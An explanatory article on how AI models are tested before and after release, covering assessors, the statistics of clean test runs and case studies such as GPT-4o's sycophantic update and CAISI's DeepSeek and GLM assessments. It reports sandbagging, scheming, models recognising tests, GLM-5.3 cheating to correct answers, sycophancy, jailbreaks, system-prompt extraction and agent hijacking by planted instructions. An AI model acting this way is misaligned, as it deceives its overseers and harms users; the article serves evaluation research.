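# Testing released AI models and assessing new ones before release: what each can and cannot establish

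## Who can test an AI model, and at what stage

Testing an AI model means giving it tasks or questions under controlled conditions and recording what it does, usually to judge how useful or dangerous it is. The company that builds a model, called its developer, tests it. Governments and independent organisations also test models, especially for abilities that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Some testing happens after release, when people outside the developer can already use the model. The rest happens before release, when only the developer and those it chooses have access. A pre-release assessment uses tests and other evidence to judge the risks of an unreleased model.

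Almost anyone can test a released model, but the results come too late to prevent its release. Tests done earlier can still affect the developer's decision to release the model. However, outsiders need the developer's permission to run them, and often get a version that the developer later changes.

A model like the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two common stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text. A further round of training, called fine-tuning, then steers it towards answers that human raters prefer.

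### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. For example, a model may be able to write a working attack on a web browser even if it never does. Testers use better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training to draw out a model's full capability, a process they call elicitation.

A propensity is what a model tends to do under given conditions, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, any shopper can speak up when a cashier hands over too much change, but some keep the money. One known propensity of language models is sycophancy, the habit of repeating users' preferred answers back to them.

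A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model's capability but leaves the capability intact. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch dangerous questions or answers. A refusal during a test is therefore evidence about a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

### The main assessors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial AI models for national security risks. Its British government counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tested leading models since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how much models can do without human help. Apollo Research, founded in London, studies whether models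 deceive the people who use or oversee them.

Several of these organisations have changed their names. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to NIST. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the work described here dates from its time as CAISI. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. METR was ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), until it became a separate organisation in December 2023.

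None of the four certifies AI systems as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI judged the science too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and described a test as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

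### From training to release and after

While a model trains, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, which staff can test as training continues. Staff can also see the weights, the training data and the record of the training run. For GPT-4, OpenAI built automated tests for content such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, so that it could compare checkpoints during training. Outsiders rarely see a model this early. UK AISI suggested in 2024 that testing should begin at this stage in some cases, for instance when a model still in training outperforms the best existing models on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

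GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, law and nuclear risk. They did red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. OpenAI revised the model in response and ran further rounds. It judged the model too awkward for these experts to use well before fine-tuning, so they worked with fine-tuned versions. These included "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but had given few safeguards, and earlier versions of "GPT-4-launch", the version released to the public. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023.

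A test result from one version of a model may not hold for another. GPT-4-early gave more detailed help with harmful requests than GPT-4-launch, so tests of the early version overstated what an ordinary user would later obtain. ARC's tests risked understating what the released model could do. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this. But ARC had only earlier versions and could not fine-tune them, and the released version was more capable in relevant ways. ARC's finding was therefore weaker evidence about the released GPT-4 than about the versions it tested.

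Later assessors also worked from checkpoints. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Between early March and late June of that year, more than 100 outside red teamers received snapshots from different points in the model's training and safety work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. They used an internal tool in the first three phases of testing and the full iPhone app, which many customers would use, only in the fourth and last. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint one week before release, along with some technical background and some of OpenAI's own test results.

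A developer's staff often use a model before its release to write code or do research. The developer holds the records of what the model does, and outsiders see only what the developer shares. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can already be dangerous at this stage, so testing before release is not enough on its own to manage risk.

Some developers next give the model to a small group of customers or partners, who can test it on their own work, usually under the developer's terms. These testers see the model's answers but seldom anything of its training. A model in limited release still counts as unreleased, because the developer chooses who has it.

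After public release, any customer, journalist, university group or rival company can test the model. They test the product as sold, with its safeguards switched on.

The product keeps changing after release. UK AISI listed the changes that it thought should prompt a new test: a significant update to the model, a link to a new tool such as web search, a longer limit on the text the model can take in, or a new option for customers to fine-tune it. Other people can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. They may publish better software for running it as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, or find a new way around its safeguards. A test result therefore needs the date of the test as well as the model's name.

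### Using a service and holding the weights

Most people use a model through a service, which runs it on computers that the developer or a hosting company controls. Users cannot look inside the model or remove the filters around it, and they may not notice when the provider replaces the model. The provider can watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard quickly or shut the service down.

Open weights are weights that a developer has published so that anyone can run and alter the model. A tester who has the weights can keep a fixed copy, repeat a test exactly, study the model's inner workings and train it further. Anyone else can do the same, including someone who wants to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

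The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

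The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards in this comparison to measure their greatest capability. The public versions keep those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, not what customers can get from each service. Producing the American figures required the developers' cooperation, even for models already on sale, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not have done it.

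### Two meanings of "future model"

People use "future model" for two different things. One is a model that exists but that the public cannot yet use. Such a model has weights, so someone with access can run it and record what it does. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, mentions evaluations of leading models "that remain unreleased", which were future models only to the public.

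The phrase may also mean a model not yet trained, such as the successor a developer plans to start next year. Nobody can test it, because there is nothing to run. Claims about it are forecasts based on the results of earlier models, the computing power the developer intends to use and whatever else is known of the plan. Such forecasts may be good, but they assume that past trends will continue.

Forecasts help assessors decide what to test. UK AISI has used scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to the resulting capability, to guess which systems would match or beat the best existing ones. It acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. Test results are not forecasts unless someone adds an argument about the future. When UK AISI published the trends from its first two years of testing, the UK government stressed that the report described what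 the systems could do in controlled tests and was "not a prediction about the future".

A model halfway through training falls under both meanings, because testers can run its latest checkpoint but can only predict how the finished model will behave. When a developer says that its "next model" will be safe, it may be referring to a model that no one can run yet, or to a version that differs from the one the public will get.

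### Pre-release testing since GPT-4

OpenAI arranged the outside testing of GPT-4 privately and picked the experts itself. It acknowledged that its selection introduced biases, because most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and the selection probably favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

Governments began testing AI models after the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US institute and UK AISI later tested two models jointly before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI published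 the o1 results in December 2024.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, experts from across government may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release, and the agreements also cover testing after release.

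CAISI needs no agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In 2026 it assessed two such models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Access to unreleased American models depends on consent, and governments can also hinder it. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

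CAISI was in a weak position by then. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Private assessors still publish some findings from before release. METR released summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

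## What a test result can and cannot prove

### Writing a claim that a test can check

A test can settle a claim only if the claim specifies the version of the model, the conditions of the test, the behaviour the testers looked for and how often they saw it. "This model is safe" is too vague to test, and so is "Kimi K3 cannot break into browsers". A testable version of the second claim is that the hosted Kimi K3 of July 2026 ran code of the attacker's choice in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. A full statement would add which tools the model had and how many attempts it made at each task, because both can change the score.

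Published research often leaves such details out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. It estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the tests. Among the full papers on newer models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a medical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without tools or web search. If its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, doctors may apply the result to much stronger systems.

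A report of a failure rate also needs to specify whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures.

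### Showing that a model can or cannot do something

One success proves that a model can do a task, such as writing a working attack, however many earlier attempts failed. The tester only has to rule out a false alarm, for example a scoring fault, ideally by reproducing the result.

A model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, or the tester may have written a poor prompt or left out a tool that the model needed. The model may also have refused the task or sandbagged, meaning that it did badly on purpose. More failures under the same conditions would not show which explanation is correct. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, the tester also needs the premise that the testing method would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

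Kaur expresses the difference as a ratio, which is how likely a result would be if the model had the capability divided by how likely it would be if the model lacked it. If a test method raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success has a ratio of about 100, which is strong evidence. For a rare behaviour, a run of failures has a ratio close to 1 however long it is, because it is almost as likely either way.

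Developers have still relied heavily on claims of inability. In 2024 they were using them as their main argument that current systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps when the argument rests on inability:

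- A red team works out how users, or the model itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
- It designs easier "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out those plans should manage.
- The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the testers fine-tune it to do them.

The conclusion also depends on premises that the failures don't establish. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability, and the red team must be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies. The model must also not gain the ability while people are using it.

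Testers can collect evidence for the premise about elicitation. For example, they can run a positive control, applying the same procedure to a model known to have the capability and counting how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report this rate. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls for a documented elicitation process that outsiders can review. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, says that testers should draw out at least as much capability as the relevant misusers could.

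Test results may not be enough to show that a model lacks a capability. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models was incapable of scheming (secretly working against the people who oversee it). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-argument that the tests were narrow and did not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Its more basic objection is that the tests recorded behaviour on specific tasks, while DeepMind claimed that the model lacked a capability.

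Sometimes a developer has to admit that it cannot show a model lacks a capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding did not show that the models could give such help.

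### How much a clean run proves

Often the claim is about how frequently a model misbehaves. Suppose that a tester runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that any one test fails. Each test then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

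(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, *n* tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

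If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that is up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure.

Public test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time.

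Kaur still thinks safety benchmarks have value. A tester needs 299 tests without a failure to put an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate, and seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit are large enough for that. An upper bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 tests, more than any of the eight contains. Clean runs therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but little evidence about rare ones, however serious.

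The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work assignments in which breaking a rule helped to meet a target. In one, the target was to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. The model could meet the target by falsifying laboratory results for ineligible patients. Each assignment had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only encouraged it.

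Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3.75% on its rate of rule-breaking. But the two versions of each assignment shared the same files and temptation, so Li and colleagues based their limit on the 40 assignments and, using a slightly more cautious formula, put it at 8.8%.

Test sets that reword a few basic requests have the same weakness. If prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group means that 520 prompts give only as much information as about 150 independent ones. Kaur also warns against counting each message from an expert attacker as a separate test, because the expert adapts each message to the last reply, so a hundred messages amount to one trial.

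### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* limit covers only conditions like those of the test. A model could pass thousands of tests and still fail on most of what users ask if the test set contains few requests of that kind. To apply the limit to real use, a tester must assume that the test requests are representative of what users ask.

Kaur checked this premise by comparing AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18, but their similarity to the real queries was 0.057, so the test sets don't represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

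A model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common. A larger sample does not correct for this change in behaviour.

The limit also gives less assurance against someone who deliberately looks for a failure, because attackers don't choose their requests at random and need to succeed only once. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker simply repeating requests has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, and can publish a successful wording for others to copy.

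Testers can run their own attacks, but each complete campaign then counts as one test, and they need to know how well it distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence of safety.

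### Carrying a result from one model to another

Test results for model A are evidence about model B only if B is no worse than A in the respect tested. People assume this when they use tests of a released model to predict its successor, or tests of an early checkpoint to predict the final model. The outside testers of GPT-4 had to rely on an early checkpoint.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much depends on it. They had in mind critical software such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Let *p*ᴬ be the known failure rate of the old system A, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system B is no worse. In the worst case, B is only as good as A if the premise is true, and fails every time if it is false. The expected failure rate of B is then:

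*c* × *p*ᴬ + (1 − *c*)

If A fails once in 1,000 uses and the assessor is 90% confident in the premise, the formula gives a worst-case failure rate for B of 0.1009, or about one in ten. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the premise, which further tests of A would not reduce.

A few direct tests of B can greatly reduce the worst-case estimate of its failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues also considered an assessor who is 99% sure that A's failure rate is below 0.1% and 90% sure that B is no worse. B's worst-case expected failure rate is 11% before any tests of B, 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and about 0.1% after a thousand. More tests without a failure cannot bring it below 0.1%, the limit set for A.

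Old results can reduce the testing that a new system needs, but they count for less than tests of the new system itself. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for about as much as 120 summer ones. The car stayed the same in that example, whereas a new AI model is a different system.

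Three kinds of similarity could support the premise for AI models. Training both models in the same way gives developers some reason to expect similar propensities. A small gap in capability makes new dangers less likely, and identical safeguards give some reason to expect similar protection. But none of these guarantees that the new model is as safe as the earlier one.

The European code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed under similar conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must not score higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference, including in propensities and safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't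 need testing by outsiders. But many successors will not meet the condition on scores, because developers usually want them to be more capable, and the condition can't be checked for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

New models are often safer than the ones they replace, but not regularly enough for an assessor to assume it. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that four broke rules more often and five less often. Results were more favourable on *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents. On 227 test set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm at least once and Opus 4.8 avoided it in all four runs. The reverse happened on only seven.

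Comparing two models requires running the same tests on both. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice in emotional conversations, but the two models had only four test scenarios in common. When the researchers ran both models on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 did better.

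### What testers can claim at each stage

In the table below, "can show" means that one verified success is enough to prove the claim, and "can bound" means that tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate. "Needs a further premise" means that tests alone cannot establish the claim, however many are run. Testers can directly bound a model's behaviour in use only after release, because only then is there public use to sample. For safeguards, the upper limit applies to complete attack campaigns of the kind the testers ran.

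| Claim | Released model | Unreleased model | Model not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the capability | can show | can show | needs a further premise |
| It lacks the capability | needs a further premise | needs a further premise | needs a further premise |
| It behaves well in use | can bound | needs a further premise | needs a further premise |
| Its safeguards hold against a stated kind of attack | can bound | can bound | needs a further premise |
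| Its successor will be safe | needs a further premise | needs a further premise | needs a further premise |

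## Testing a model that has already been released

Tests by outsiders are often the only safety testing of a released model that the public sees. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine of those 31 had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

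### How to run a test

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a good example of the procedure. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July.

A tester starts by recording the exact version of the model and the date. Even a tester who has the weights may have several versions to choose from. CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to offer that copy to its own customers. A tester who uses a provider's service can repeat some of the early tests at the end, which can help show whether the provider changed the model in the meantime.

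Tests through the service support claims about what customers get, while tests on the weights support claims about what anyone who downloads the model can get from it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers under its own control. It warned that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A tester who runs the model can set it up badly and make it look weaker than it is. To rule this out, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

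The tester should choose the tests before seeing any results. Some should be private, because the answers to public tests may be in the training data. The choice of tests made a large difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. On the tests its developer chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

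Models being compared need the same tools and the same budget for each task. Their safeguard settings may need to differ depending on the question. CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to compare capabilities, as in the Kimi K3 assessment, but left them on to compare safeguards. In both cases it kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so a determined user might get more out of them than CAISI did.

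Small details of elicitation can change a score. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

Repeated attempts matter most for abilities that show up only occasionally. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reported that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who made only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

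Testers also need to read the records of successful runs, because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular had found GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, doing this.

The published report should give the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error, so that others can check the work. Scores for the same model can vary even within one institute. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, the set of browser-attack tasks, and its joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later gave 24%. A gap of a few points between two reports may therefore come from the set-up rather than the models.

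If the tests reveal a serious flaw, the tester should tell the developer before publishing details that an attacker could use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests of a released model examine the product people use, including its filters, its updates and its system prompt (the hidden instructions the developer gives it). Everyday use also provides evidence, because people make requests that no tester thought of.

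On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why its checks had not stopped the update:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
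- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Staff who tried the model by hand had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

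The update scored well, but a few experienced staff had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also drew on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval could pass it because of its sycophancy. A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

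OpenAI monitored how people used the update over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April this monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have encountered the fault in those few days.

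Outsiders also investigated. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt. Pliny compared it with the prompt in use after the withdrawal and picked out instructions that might have encouraged the flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's published rules for its models. But outsiders could not examine the reward signals, which OpenAI thought were the main cause.

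After users noticed the sycophancy, OpenAI promised to test for it before future launches and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Users noticed the sycophancy quickly because it was common and easy to see. They may take much longer to notice a rare fault, or one that they mistake for good service.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

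In September 2025 CAISI published a study comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's own service.

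The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Across 13 performance benchmarks, one American model achieved similar results to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

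The models differed much more on security. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert a model from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

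CAISI also looked for political slant. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

CAISI tested downloaded copies, so its security figures apply to businesses that run the models themselves. They don't show how often DeepSeek's own app would have refused. The US government also had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates". Even so, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a minor choice of method to explain. The cost finding is weaker because it depends on a single American model.

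### What changed in 2026

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro had overtaken it by April 2026 but was still about eight months behind the leading American models.

To estimate such gaps, CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is:

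*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

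The cost comparison had reversed since the 2025 study. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

GLM-5.2, a model from another company, also had better results on security. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it succeeded, and it refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software and had no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

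CAISI's latest assessment of a Chinese model covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. In findings published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Several other teams also tested it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison would be more convincing if an independent team repeated it.

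The teams disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to the best American models. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Relying partly on Anthropic's findings, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both findings may be right, because a model can catch up at one kind of attack before it catches up across a whole set of cyber tests.

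CAISI and UK AISI agreed more closely about GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks. Two institutes can check each other's results in this way whenever both have access to the model.

### Limits of testing from outside

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial service can hide how much the model can do, and that limits on requests may prevent testers from collecting enough results.

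Services also change without notice. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Two researchers who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT, one on 23 April and the other on 26 April, would have tested different models under the same name. After OpenAI withdrew the update, ChatGPT users could no longer repeat a test on the faulty version. Charnock and colleagues therefore want testers to keep access to versions that the developer has replaced.

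The results may also arrive after the harm has occurred. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 was published 34 days after the model's release, and attackers could use the model in the meantime. The results also don't cover the developer's next model, unless someone can show that the two models are similar enough.

### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

A service's terms of use can bar testing altogether. They may forbid customers from trying to get around the safeguards, which a safety tester needs to do. The company may close the account of a tester who breaks the terms, or threaten legal action, and some researchers will decide that the work isn't worth the risk.

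Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that AI had fallen far behind software security, where researchers have well-established ways to report the flaws they find. They called for three changes:

- Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency.
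- Developers would open programmes for reporting a broad range of flaws. They would borrow from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security holes, and would include a legal safe harbour, a promise to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

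The GPT-4o case suggests why a programme should accept reports of many kinds of flaws. A programme limited to security holes would have excluded a report that the model had started to flatter people.

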